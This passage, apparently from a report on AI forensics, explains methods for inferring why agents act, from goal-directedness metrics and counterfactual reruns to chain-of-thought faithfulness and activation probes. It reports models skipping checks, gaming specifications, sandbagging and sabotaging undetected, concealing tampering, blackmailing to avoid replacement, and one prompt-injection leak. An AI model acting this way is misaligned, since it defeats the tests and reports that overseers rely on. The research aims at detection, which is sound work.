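The score also cannot separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it will score at least as high for pursuing the intermediate outcome as for pursuing the distant one. For example, if the user's impression depends entirely on the agent's final message, an agent that tries to shape the impression will score at least as high for trying to shape the message.

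Computing MEG requires running various policies in the agent's environment and may be impractical in large settings. MacDermott and colleagues also warn that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would reveal little, for the same reason as scoring the mouse on its turns. A low score may only mean that the investigator left out the right variable. This dependence on the investigator's choices partly supports Rajcic and Søgaard's scepticism about objective measurement.

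### Allowing for what the agent can do

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may want the cheese as much as any other and still score badly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how far a model uses the abilities it has towards a goal it has been given:

GD = (actual return − random return) / (best return within the model's abilities − random return)

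The return is the model's average score on the task. If a model scores 6, random actions score 2, and the best the model could do with its abilities is 8, then GD = (6 − 2)/(8 − 2) = 0.67. A GD of 1 means the model performed as well as its abilities allow, even if a more capable model would have done better.

It is hard to estimate the best result a model's abilities allow. Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that divide into smaller ones and tested each part separately. In one task, a model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks were 5 to 10 centimetres tall, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10% of the height. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by an agent that made those errors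 and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. They took the average height of these towers as the best the model could be expected to achieve. In other tasks, the models divided blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, built the towers despite random disturbances, or did all of this while also having to measure the blocks.

The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since replaced by newer ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness (a score of 1). Even they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring, though the gap was too small to be certain. Several models reached full goal-directedness when they only had to work out how to divide the blocks. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at following a building plan in isolation but did no better than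 the other models on the whole task, so they scored lower on building the towers. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks.

All the models took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without taking any. A test showed that longer inputs did not explain the drop. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

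This method addresses part of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because it replaces a guess about the planner with a measurement. An auditor of the invoice run could do something similar by asking the agent only to get the full suite to finish. If the agent raised the time limit and waited, lack of ability would be a poor explanation for the shortcut.

But the measurement itself assumes that models try their hardest on the small tasks. If the model in the worked example was also holding back on those, its true best might be 10, which would make its goal-directedness 0.5 instead of 0.67. A low score also doesn't show what the model was pursuing instead. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep outputs short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times.

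### Turning observations into a graph of intentions

Some investigators can see only what an agent does, with no access to its abilities, training or internals. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this situation in *Intention-aware policy graphs*. They tested it on agents playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks sharing a kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, collect it in a dish and deliver it.

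The investigator first chooses a vocabulary of simple facts, such as what the cook is holding, the condition of the pot and which move leads to the nearest onion. Each combination of these facts is a state, shown as a point in the graph. The investigator then counts how often the agent took each action in each state and which state followed. These counts give the probabilities on the links between points, so the investigator can trace every number in the graph to specific observations. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the work, emphasises this advantage.

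Next, a person proposes desires that the agent might have. Each desire consists of a set of states and an action that would fulfil it there, such as interacting with the serving counter while holding soup. The agent's intention to fulfil desire d from state s is the probability that it will go on to do so:

I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(a_d | last state of the path)

The sum covers every path from s to a state where the action a_d would fulfil the desire for the first time. Suppose the invoice agent reaches the state "twelve tests passed" in 80% of runs after a timeout, and from there commits with the check switched off 90% of the time. If no other path leads to that commit, the agent's intention after a timeout is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

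The investigator also sets a commitment threshold, the lowest probability at which to credit the agent with an intention. At a threshold of 0.5, the investigator would credit the invoice agent with this intention after a timeout, but at 0.8 they would not. Lowering the threshold raises coverage, which Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call interpretability, but reduces reliability. Coverage is the share of time in which the agent has at least one attributed intention. Reliability is the probability that the agent fulfils an intention once the investigator has attributed it.

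The researchers built each graph from 1,500 games of up to 400 steps and proposed three desires: to start filling an empty pot, to add an onion to a partly filled one, and to deliver soup. The results below use a threshold of 0.5.

| Agent and kitchen | Coverage | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent, kitchen divided between the cooks | 77% | 91% |
| Trained agents that specialise in delivering, single cramped kitchen | About 15% | Very high |
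| Agent acting at random, single cramped kitchen | Below 0.1% | Apparently high |

The random agent shows why reliability should be considered together with coverage. In a few states, random moves were likely to fulfil a desire eventually, so the method correctly predicted the outcome but attributed an intention to an agent that had none. The delivering agents had low coverage because they spent most of their time apparently idle. In the divided kitchen, the second cook could not reach the pot or the serving counter, so none of the three desires explained its behaviour. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest adding new desires in such a case, such as putting an onion on the shared counter. An investigator can therefore use gaps in coverage to find where the list of suspected goals is incomplete.

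"Intention" has a weaker meaning here than in Ward and colleagues' definition. If someone added "destroy Alice's car" to the list of Bob's desires, a graph built from many such fires would attribute that intention to him, because burning the garage reliably destroys the car. The method measures what an agent is likely to bring about and can't distinguish a goal from a foreseeable side effect. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs can't be used to answer counterfactual questions, which would require a causal model. The method also needs far more observations than a single incident provides, and states must be described with few enough facts that they recur. Those conditions are easier to meet in a kitchen game than in a software project.

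### Agents that carry on without a task

All these methods look for a goal that predicts the agent's actions. But a language model may produce a sensible next action based largely on the situation and little on what the user asked for. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested this by stopping agents partway through a run and replacing the task description with "xxxx". They kept the history of earlier actions, the current observation and the available actions, and told the models they could ask the user a question instead of acting.

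They used 400 such moments from ALFWorld (household chores described in text), ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). They collected ten responses per moment from each of five models. The table shows the percentage of responses in which the model kept acting.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3 | 36.7 | 94.6 |
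| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8 | 41.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5 | 91.8 | 99.2 |

The models generally carried on more often when the situation suggested a next step, such as when an agent had picked up a phone and reached a closed safe. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when there was such a cue and in 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

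Some models acknowledged that the task was missing but acted anyway. In WebShop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did this in 920 of the 960 responses in which it acted. On a page for curtains, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the goal was not stated. It then reasoned that the user must have wanted grey, because it had just selected grey itself, and bought the curtains.

The models may still have had a goal in these tests. The histories came from runs in which the agent knew its task, so a model could often make a reasonable guess at the task from the earlier steps. Liu and colleagues removed explicit statements of the task but left these clues in. In a stronger test, they replaced the original task with one for which the next recorded action was wrong. They ran this test on smaller open models while fine-tuning them on recorded runs. In most settings, the models repeated the wrong action more often as training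 went on, while the share of their attention on the task description tended to fall. One fine-tuned model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the training itself may be responsible. A model can predict a recorded action by checking the task or by continuing a familiar sequence, and the training rewards both equally. They added a penalty that applies when changing the task affects the model's predictions less than it did before training. Qwen3-8B's average success rate on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. They did not run the fine-tuning experiments on the largest commercial models, so it is unclear how far this explanation applies to those models.

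The findings weaken any inference from an action to a goal when the context would have prompted the same action without that goal. An agent that puts a book on a shelf may want the book there, or it may be finishing a routine that began when it picked the book up. Inverse reinforcement learning would attribute the same preference to the agent in both cases. MEG could also give the same high score in both if the investigator tested the agent only in situations where the routine serves the task.

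In the invoice run, the twelve passing tests may have made a commit the obvious next step. An auditor could repeatedly restart the agent from that point with the task changed to "find the fault but commit nothing". If the agent committed just as often, the commit would be poor evidence that it was trying to complete its assigned task. It might still have a general desire to look productive, which would lead it to commit under either instruction.

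## How do investigators test why an agent acted?

Restarting the invoice agent with a different task is a small example of model forensics, a method that Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026) developed for working out why a model did something alarming. The title of their paper, *Model Incrimination*, is their earlier name for the method. The investigator reads the agent's chain of thought for possible motives, then changes the prompt or the environment to see which of them can explain the behaviour. Any behaviour still fits many goals, but comparing a handful of plausible motives is more manageable than considering every possible reward function.

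### Turning reasoning text into predictions

An investigator starts by reading many runs, including some in which the agent behaved well, and lists every motive that the agent's reasoning suggests. These motives are hypotheses, since the reasoning may omit or misstate what drove the action. As a control, the investigator then removes the feature that seems to have prompted the behaviour and checks whether the behaviour stops.

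The investigator can then remove a suspected cause and measure how much less often the behaviour occurs, or predict what a suspected motive would lead the agent to do in a new situation and check whether the agent does it. Both kinds of experiment rely on the idea behind Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition, that how an agent adapts to changes in its situation is evidence of what it intends.

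An edit is most useful when the rival motives predict different results. For the invoice run, an auditor could try three edits.

| Change to the situation | If the agent is avoiding a wait | If it wants to look successful | If it is sparing the team a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another service will run the suite overnight, so the agent can stop at once | Fewer shortcuts | No change | No change |
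| The user watches every command as it runs | No change | Fewer shortcuts | No change |
| The team says it doesn't need the fix until next week | No change | No change | Fewer shortcuts |

If the overnight service were the only edit that reduced the shortcuts, the auditor would have a good case that the agent was avoiding a wait. If every edit reduced them a little, the agent probably had several reasons, and separating them would take more work.

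### The funding email

Singh and colleagues faced that difficulty in their most detailed case. They asked Kimi K2.5, another Moonshot AI model, to improve an email pitching a company in Myanmar to investors. A legal review in the company's files showed that 73% of its revenue came from a government security agency, which used the company's product to track the Rohingya, a persecuted ethnic minority. They also told the model in the prompt that it was working in an automated workflow whose logs people rarely checked.

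Kimi K2.5 could improve the email as asked, refuse, or add its concerns to the email. It disclosed the surveillance in 65% of runs, based on Gemini 3 Pro's classification of the results. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with mundane content, the rate fell to 0%, so Kimi K2.5 wasn't just adding warnings to emails out of habit. Another model, DeepSeek V3.2, never disclosed the surveillance.

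The researchers listed possible motives based on the reasoning text. The model might have objected to the surveillance on ethical grounds, thought the law required disclosure, or wanted to protect the investors or the company. It might also have been more willing to act because it believed nobody else would catch the problem. The researchers then edited the situation to test these ideas.

| Change to the situation | Runs with disclosure |
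|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The product tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| The prompt doesn't mention the automated workflow | 51% |
| The legal review says investors face no risk | 54% |
| The legal review says the operations are lawful | 56% |
| The company is in Sweden | 59% |
| The prompt warns that disclosure would badly damage the company | 64% |
| Several of the main factors removed together | About 3% |

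Removing the ethical content changed the rate far more than any of the other single edits. Protecting the company seems to have mattered little, because the rate barely moved when disclosure would clearly harm the company. But no single edit brought the rate close to zero, so the model must have had more than one reason.

Testing the factors one at a time also hid some of those reasons. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no significant difference in the original situation. The researchers then removed several other factors and tried the move again, both with and without a cue that the company was misrepresenting its business.

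| | Misrepresentation cue present | Misrepresentation cue removed |
|---|---|---|
| Company in Myanmar | 18% | 19% |
| Company in Sweden | 13% | 3% |

Moving the company alone lowered the rate by 5 points, and removing the cue alone raised it by 1. If these effects added up, making both changes would have given a rate of about 14%, but the actual rate was 3%, probably because either factor could prompt a disclosure without the other. An investigator who tests only single changes could therefore wrongly dismiss both factors. Testing every combination avoids this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Six factors that can each be present or absent produce 64 versions of the situation.

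Disclosure also depended on the recipient. The model disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board, 65% to new investors and 56% to a company considering buying it. The rate was 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. Singh and colleagues concluded that the model was mainly protecting people who might lose money by acting on incomplete information. The low rate for landlords only weakly supports this, because a warning about surveillance would look out of place in an email to them. The low rates for the reporter and the regulator are more persuasive, since a model that wanted to expose the abuse would have had good reason to tell them.

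The model's own explanations did not match the experimental results well. When it had to justify its edits to the email, it cited investor protection in every run with disclosure, legal compliance in 97% and ethical concerns in 84%. It put human rights first only when the researchers asked it to rank its motives.

The experiments support the finding that the content about surveillance of people was the main cause of the disclosures. The interpretation that the model acted out of ethical concern also relies on its reasoning text, where it often described the surveillance as wrong. A developer could use the causal finding without accepting that interpretation, for example to predict which documents would lead the model to depart from its instructions.

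### A shortcut without a cover-up

Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed a type check in 13% of runs instead of fixing all the errors that blocked its commit. The investigators tested why it did so and whether it knew the shortcut was unwanted. Its reasoning included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", and sometimes the claim that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

The investigators derived a prediction from each of two explanations. If the model was avoiding effort, it should take the shortcut less often as the number of errors fell, and the rate did fall smoothly. If it mistakenly thought it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes recommend doing so when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did. These results make a strong case that the model was avoiding effort, because a simple misunderstanding of the task would not explain why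 it took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors.

To test whether the model knew the developer would disapprove of the shortcut, the investigators let it choose between a broad review of its work, which would expose the shortcut, and a narrow one, which would not. If the model were trying to hide the shortcut, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after taking the shortcut than after fixing all the errors, but the investigators found no such difference.

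This is weak evidence that the model didn't know. It may have suspected a test, or failed to see how the choice of review would affect it. It may also have been willing to break the instruction but not to hide that it had, and an agent that knowingly breaks an instruction is misaligned whether or not it hides it.

The value of a negative result therefore depends on how likely the test was to catch a model that did know. Suppose a model that didn't know would always pass, and an auditor initially puts the chance that this model knew at 50%. If the test catches 90% of models that know, a pass lowers that chance to about 9%. If the test catches only 10%, a pass lowers it to about 47%. An investigator could estimate the catch rate by first giving the test to a model known to hide its shortcuts. Without such a check, the investigators were right to treat the question as open.

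### How often is the explanation benign?

In several cases, a closer look made alarming behaviour seem less sinister. One was the shutdown resistance that disappeared when investigators clarified the instructions. In another, Gemini 3 Pro was explicitly told to use only one tool, but broke that instruction when the tool was corrupted. This looked like deliberate deception, but it stopped once the instructions explained what to do if the tool failed. In a third, DeepSeek R1 did badly on a mathematics test after reading that a high score would affect its deployment. It had often taken the document as an instruction to underperform.

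The evidence for a benign explanation is sometimes thin. Researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to write a prompt that would make an older model, GPT-3.5, better at mathematics. Kimi often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt, but stopped when it had to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so. The researchers attributed the copying to poor judgement. However, a model that knew it was cheating might also stop when asked about it, because it could infer from the question that someone was checking.

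"Benign" also covers both mistakes, such as the confusion over shutdown, and deliberate actions. Some Gemini models recognised that a test was looking for a particular harmful action and took it, apparently because they thought the test called for it. That may not reveal a hostile goal, but a developer would still want to prevent it, since a model could mistake a real situation for such a test.

The number of innocent explanations on record may reflect the choice of cases as much as the models. Researchers have most reason to investigate behaviour whose cause is unclear, and a surprising innocent explanation makes a better example than an obvious case of misalignment. Artificial tests also often contain conflicting instructions, which are likely to confuse a model. Finally, misalignment is harder to establish than an innocent explanation. One edit that makes the behaviour disappear can support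 an innocent explanation, but investigators have to rule out every innocent explanation proposed before they can conclude that a model is misaligned.

Studies that start from a type of behaviour instead of a puzzling incident give less reassuring results. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined specification gaming, in which a model meets the literal terms of a task but defeats its purpose. All the frontier models tested did this across varied tasks, and xAI's Grok 4 had some of the highest rates. *Model Incrimination* reports that such cheating is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones. In *Towards understanding score-seeking in LLMs* (2026), Mallen, Deeb and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, conclude that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to cheat because it raises their score. Tests support this simple explanation,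 but it does not make the cheating innocent.

Improvement on a well-known test may not extend to other situations. Anthropic has reported large reductions in harmful behaviour in its original blackmail tests, but its researchers found new concerning behaviour when they explored a broad range of simulated deployments. Because they were searching for failures, their results don't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use. Similarly, the collected benign cases don't show how often alarming behaviour is innocent.

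Investigators can rule out innocent explanations in advance. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that often recognised tests of its alignment, reasoned at length, and still chose the misaligned action. The researchers built a minimal setting where they could tell the model that it was in a test of cheating, then add that cheating would be misaligned, then add that they did not want it to cheat. If a model still cheats after being told all three, confusion about the instructions is a much less plausible explanation.

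In another case that Singh and colleagues studied, the true explanation was unexpected but not innocent. While taking a simple mathematics test, DeepSeek R1 found a note from an earlier copy of itself. The note said that the copy had made the questions too easy so that nobody could accurately assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. When the researchers asked whether anything about the test was suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. When the note said instead that the copy had tampered for fun, R1 concealed it in only 1 of 86 runs, so it could recognize that the note was relevant to the question.

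When the researchers attributed the tampering to a whistleblowing employee rather than an earlier copy of R1, concealment fell to 7.4%. An ethical objection to weapons wouldn't seem to explain the drop, because it shouldn't depend on who had tampered with the test. R1 often reasoned that it was the same model as the earlier copy and should act consistently with it. It expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions, 12.2% and 16.6%, which counts against the explanation that it simply trusted a note from itself more.

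### Tracing an action to a step or a sentence

The researchers also tested R1's reasoning directly by resampling it. Whenever R1 wrote a sentence about being the same model as the earlier copy, they discarded it and had R1 write another. Concealment fell from 46.9% to 33.0%, so these sentences contributed to the decision, though R1 still concealed the tampering in many runs without them. Resampling can also measure the effect of a single sentence. The investigator restarts the model 50 times from just before the sentence and 50 times from just after it, then compares how often each set of runs ends in the action.

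A long agent run may contain thousands of sentences, so an investigator needs a way to narrow the search. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, automated this by using the probabilities that a language model assigns to text. They divide the run into components, such as a user message, a tool result or a piece of reasoning, and reveal them to the model one at a time. After each component i, they calculate the log probability of the action that the agent eventually took, written a:

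ψᵢ = log p(a | components 1 to i)

The component's score is the gain gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁, which shows how much more likely the action became when that component arrived. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the invoice run might look like this:

| Component revealed | Probability of a commit with the check switched off | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instructions and the two-line edit | 0.01 | – |
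| The suite times out | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The agent reasons that the suite is slow and the change tiny | 0.40 | 1.39 |
| The twelve invoice tests pass | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The timeout has the largest gain because it made the commit ten times as likely. The method then scores each sentence within the high-scoring components by combining two measurements:

Drop = log p(a | everything so far) − log p(a | everything so far without the sentence)

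Hold = log p(a | the sentence alone) − log p(a | everything so far)

Drop is high if the action becomes less likely without the sentence, and Hold is high if the sentence alone makes the action likely. Suppose that deleting "the suite is slow" from the agent's reasoning lowers the probability of the commit from 0.40 to 0.15, and that the sentence alone gives a probability of 0.05. Its Drop is 0.98, its Hold is −2.08 and its total is −1.10. If "the change is tiny" has a total of −2.86, "the suite is slow" ranks higher. Negative totals are not a problem because only the ranking matters.

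Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight runs they had constructed with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. In one, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this to an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800. In another, an assistant leaked a private address after reading an email, and the method traced the leak to a hidden command in the email to ignore previous instructions.

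Five people separately marked the sentences they thought had contributed most to each action, and the researchers kept only those all five had marked. The method ranked one of these sentences first 94% of the time. The figure was 81% both for simply deleting each sentence and measuring the drop in probability, and for ContextCite, which estimates each sentence's influence from many random deletions. With only eight runs, these differences could be due to chance.

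Agreement with human readers is also an imperfect test, because people mark the sentences that look like good reasons for an action. A method that found an odd but real cause, such as R1 acting to stay consistent with its earlier copy, could score badly. The test also didn't check whether the method had chosen the right components.

The gains depend on the order of events. If the timeout leads to a shortcut only because the user has asked for a quick fix, the whole gain is still assigned to the timeout because it came second. Deleting one sentence may also have little effect if another makes the same point, as with the masking problem in the funding email. The investigator also needs access to the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models often don't provide. Qian and colleagues warn that interpreting the scores automatically in large real-world systems needs further research.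 For now, an auditor could use the scores to choose which steps to test with edits and reruns. A high score may point to what triggered an action, but the auditor would still have to work out what goal the action served.

### Harming others to protect a goal

A single incident doesn't show how a model's choices change as the stakes rise. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) systematically varied the stakes in conflicts where a model can protect the goal in its prompt only by doing something harmful, such as blackmailing an executive to avoid being replaced. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts, with stakes ranging from short delays and routine disruptions to 100 deaths. All the results come from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older, medium-sized model from Alibaba.

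In the simplest version, the prompt described a conflict in a few lines and the model answered with one of two letters, one for harm and one for refusal. The researchers read the score the model gave each letter before choosing. The margin d is the harm letter's score minus the refusal letter's, and the probability of the harmful choice is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). This probability is 50% at a margin of 0 and 88% at a margin of 2.

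The researchers also asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe. From its answers they placed every goal on a scale of importance, G, and every harm on a scale of severity, H. They then tested whether the two scales could predict the margin:

d ≈ α + β₁G − β₂H

The coefficients α, β₁ and β₂ are constants fitted to the data. The formula explained 56% of the variation among conflicts that the researchers left out of the fitting, compared with 23% for importance alone and 30% for severity alone. It did almost as well on goals and harms that did not appear in the fitting data at all. The model was therefore more likely to cause a given harm for a goal that it rated as more important, as one would expect if it were weighing the goal against the harm. This graded response is stronger evidence of a motive than a single harmful choice, as was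 Kimi K2 Thinking's response to the number of type errors. But the two scales leave over 40% of the variation unexplained, and much of it comes from particular goals and harms that had more or less influence than their ratings implied.

The researchers tested whether the model would act on its choice by inserting each answer into the transcript in turn and telling the model to call a tool. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the harmful answer and about 3% of the time after the refusal. It may partly have been staying consistent with the inserted answer, which was explicit, appeared to be its own, and came right before the action. Jaipersaud and Creager caution that the result may not hold for agents with more freedom.

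How the researchers presented a conflict made a large difference. They placed 94 of the conflicts in fictional workplaces and measured how often the model took the harmful action.

| How the model met the conflict | Harmful action |
|---|---|
| One prompt with all the facts, answer in a sentence | 47.8% |
| One prompt with all the facts, answer as a tool call | 73.8% |
| A mailbox with the relevant messages open and the harmful option stated | 45.3% |
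| The same mailbox, but the model must work out the harmful option | 25.4% |
| A mailbox in which the model must also find the messages | 2.8% |

The last rate looks reassuring, but it doesn't mean that the model usually refused. Jaipersaud and Creager divide the harmful-action rate into two parts:

rate of harmful action = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

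In the last mailbox, 84% of runs ended without the model either taking the harmful action or refusing it. The model took the harmful action in about 18% of the remaining runs, or about 2.8% of all runs. These numbers are rough, because another language model classified the runs, and a researcher who checked 30 of them agreed with it on only 25. Even so, an auditor who reruns an incident should count undecided runs separately from refusals. If an agent rarely misbehaves because it rarely notices the opportunity, a more capable version may misbehave more often.

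The researchers assigned all the goals in this study, so it provides little evidence about motives that a model acquires in training. Its design could still help test for such motives. An auditor who suspects that the invoice agent wants to look successful could vary how much success seems to matter and how much damage an untested commit would do, then check whether how often the agent takes the shortcut changes with each.

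### When an edit changes too much or too little

All these experiments depend on the investigator knowing what an edit has changed. In a variant of the funding email, the government was using the surveillance to relocate people for construction projects. A general statement that the operations were lawful reduced disclosure from 62% to 33%. A statement citing specific laws, which should have been at least as convincing, reduced it only to 46%. Singh and colleagues could not explain the difference. The general statement may have changed something besides the model's view of the law, so investigators can't assume that legality accounts for the whole 29-point drop.

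An edit can also fail to remove everything it was meant to remove. After the researchers replaced the surveillance of people with surveillance of vehicles, the model still cited ethical concerns in 26% of its justifications, down from 84%. Some of the remaining disclosures may have had an ethical motive, so ethics may matter more than the fall in disclosures from 65% to 35% suggests.

Added text can have effects of its own. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, withheld a record that an agent needed for its decision. In one version, the person making the request also claimed that someone had checked the record and found it satisfactory. The agents responded more to this claim, which conflicted with the record's absence, than to the missing record alone. An auditor who tells an agent "the tests have already passed" may likewise learn how it treats the user's word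 rather than how it treats test results.

Investigators can reduce these problems by rereading the agent's reasoning after each edit and by making the same change in several ways. If different wordings of an edit have similar effects, those effects are less likely to come from one particular phrasing. Jaipersaud and Creager used ten versions of each conflict in their test of choices and actions.

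A counterfactual test also requires that the investigator be able to reproduce the incident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* cites a scheme that sorts the traces an agent leaves into context, configuration, execution, model interaction and scheduling. A gap in any of these could make a rerun differ from the original. If the agent used a live website that has since changed, a language model can simulate the site's replies, but the agent may notice that something is artificial.

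Rare behaviour is difficult to study even with perfect records. If an agent misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, an investigator needs about 3,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it happen again, and many more to measure the effect of an edit. Restarting the agent just before the action would probably make most of these reruns unnecessary. But the reasoning that led to the action would be the same in every rerun, so the investigator would learn little about what caused that reasoning.

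## What do stated reasons and internal activations reveal?

Investigators get most of the motives they test from the agent's chain of thought. If that text leaves out the real reason for an action, they may never think to test for it. They can also look for motives in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, but these are much harder to interpret than sentences.

### Testing whether reasoning is faithful

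A chain of thought is faithful if it states the factors that actually influenced the model's answer or action. Researchers usually test this by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical setup. A model answers a multiple-choice question, say with B. The researchers then ask again but begin the prompt with "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint presumably changed its answer. The score is

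faithfulness = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

Faithfulness is the share of hint-changed answers for which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint and reported faithfulness of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint for 39.7% of its changed answers, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so for 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did, so an auditor can't assume that a rate measured on one model holds for another.

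Small differences between models' scores mean little, because the scores depend on what researchers count as acknowledging a hint. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that invited the model to agree with someone, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance.

The test can also be too strict or too lenient. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider an option and choose it after finding a good argument for it. The reasoning would then omit the hint but include the steps that produced the answer. Conversely, a model may mention the hint only when it checks its final answer, even though the hint didn't shape its reasoning. To separate such cases, *Thought Branches* (2025)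 restarts the model from different points in its reasoning and measures how the distribution of answers changes. This can show whether a hint acts through one bad step or as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences.

The most worrying results for audits concern which influences models leave out of their stated reasons. Young cites a study of DeepSeek R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. When Chen and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. If training had taught the invoice agent that finished tasks earn reward, its reasoning might never mention that influence.

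An auditor should also demand the reasoning text, not just the final answer. A keyword search of Young's data found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the answers. Young concludes that models recognise the influence and suppress it. A milder explanation is that answers normally justify a conclusion without describing how the model reached it.

### Reasoning that is becoming harder to monitor

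An auditor can use incomplete reasoning text as long as it contains enough for a reader to notice the behaviour in question, a property researchers call monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. According to Gizmodo, the model's system card, in which OpenAI reports its tests of the model, calls the drop in monitorability "a substantial decrease".

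When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, because a model has to write more down when a task is hard.

These results mostly show what Astra can do when instructed to hide, and OpenAI's other tests found that it breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But if an agent can leave incriminating material out of its reasoning, a chain of thought without any is weaker evidence that the agent had no bad motive. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

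The problem may grow as developers change how they build models. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more computation before writing each word. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies following its example and extending the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

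For now, reasoning text remains the easiest source of hypotheses. A false reason in the text leads an investigator to run an unnecessary experiment, but the experiment should show that the reason is false. This happened with Kimi K2.5, whose stated reasons for its disclosures didn't match the causes that researchers measured. A missing reason is a bigger problem, although it may appear in the model's reasoning text in another run.

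### Reading activations and changing them

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. Each layer of the model computes a list of numbers for every token, and these lists are the model's activations. In GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, each list has 2,880 numbers.

To train a probe, researchers collect many labeled examples, record the model's activations on each, and fit a small classifier that predicts the label from the activations. They then test it on new examples. An auditor of the invoice agent could record activations as the agent writes its final message, half from runs in which the full test suite passed and half from runs in which it didn't. A probe that distinguished the two groups would show that the agent's activations contained information about whether the suite had passed when the agent told the user that it had.

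A successful probe would not show that the information affected the message, because a model can carry information it never uses. The probe might also have detected something that correlates with a skipped test suite, such as a shorter log. And a powerful enough classifier can compute the answer from other information in the activations, even if the model never computed it.

An intervention tests more directly whether the agent uses the information. The investigator changes the activations during a run and observes what the agent does next. In activation patching, the investigator replaces activations with ones from a different run. In steering, the investigator adds a vector, a fixed list of numbers that corresponds to some concept. If a vector for "the suite was skipped" made the agent's message more honest, and a random vector of the same size did not, then the information probably affects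 what the agent reports. The random vector is an important control because any large enough disturbance can change a model's behaviour. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, since the model may store the same information in several places and the investigator may have changed only one.

### An agent in a grid, and a key it didn't need

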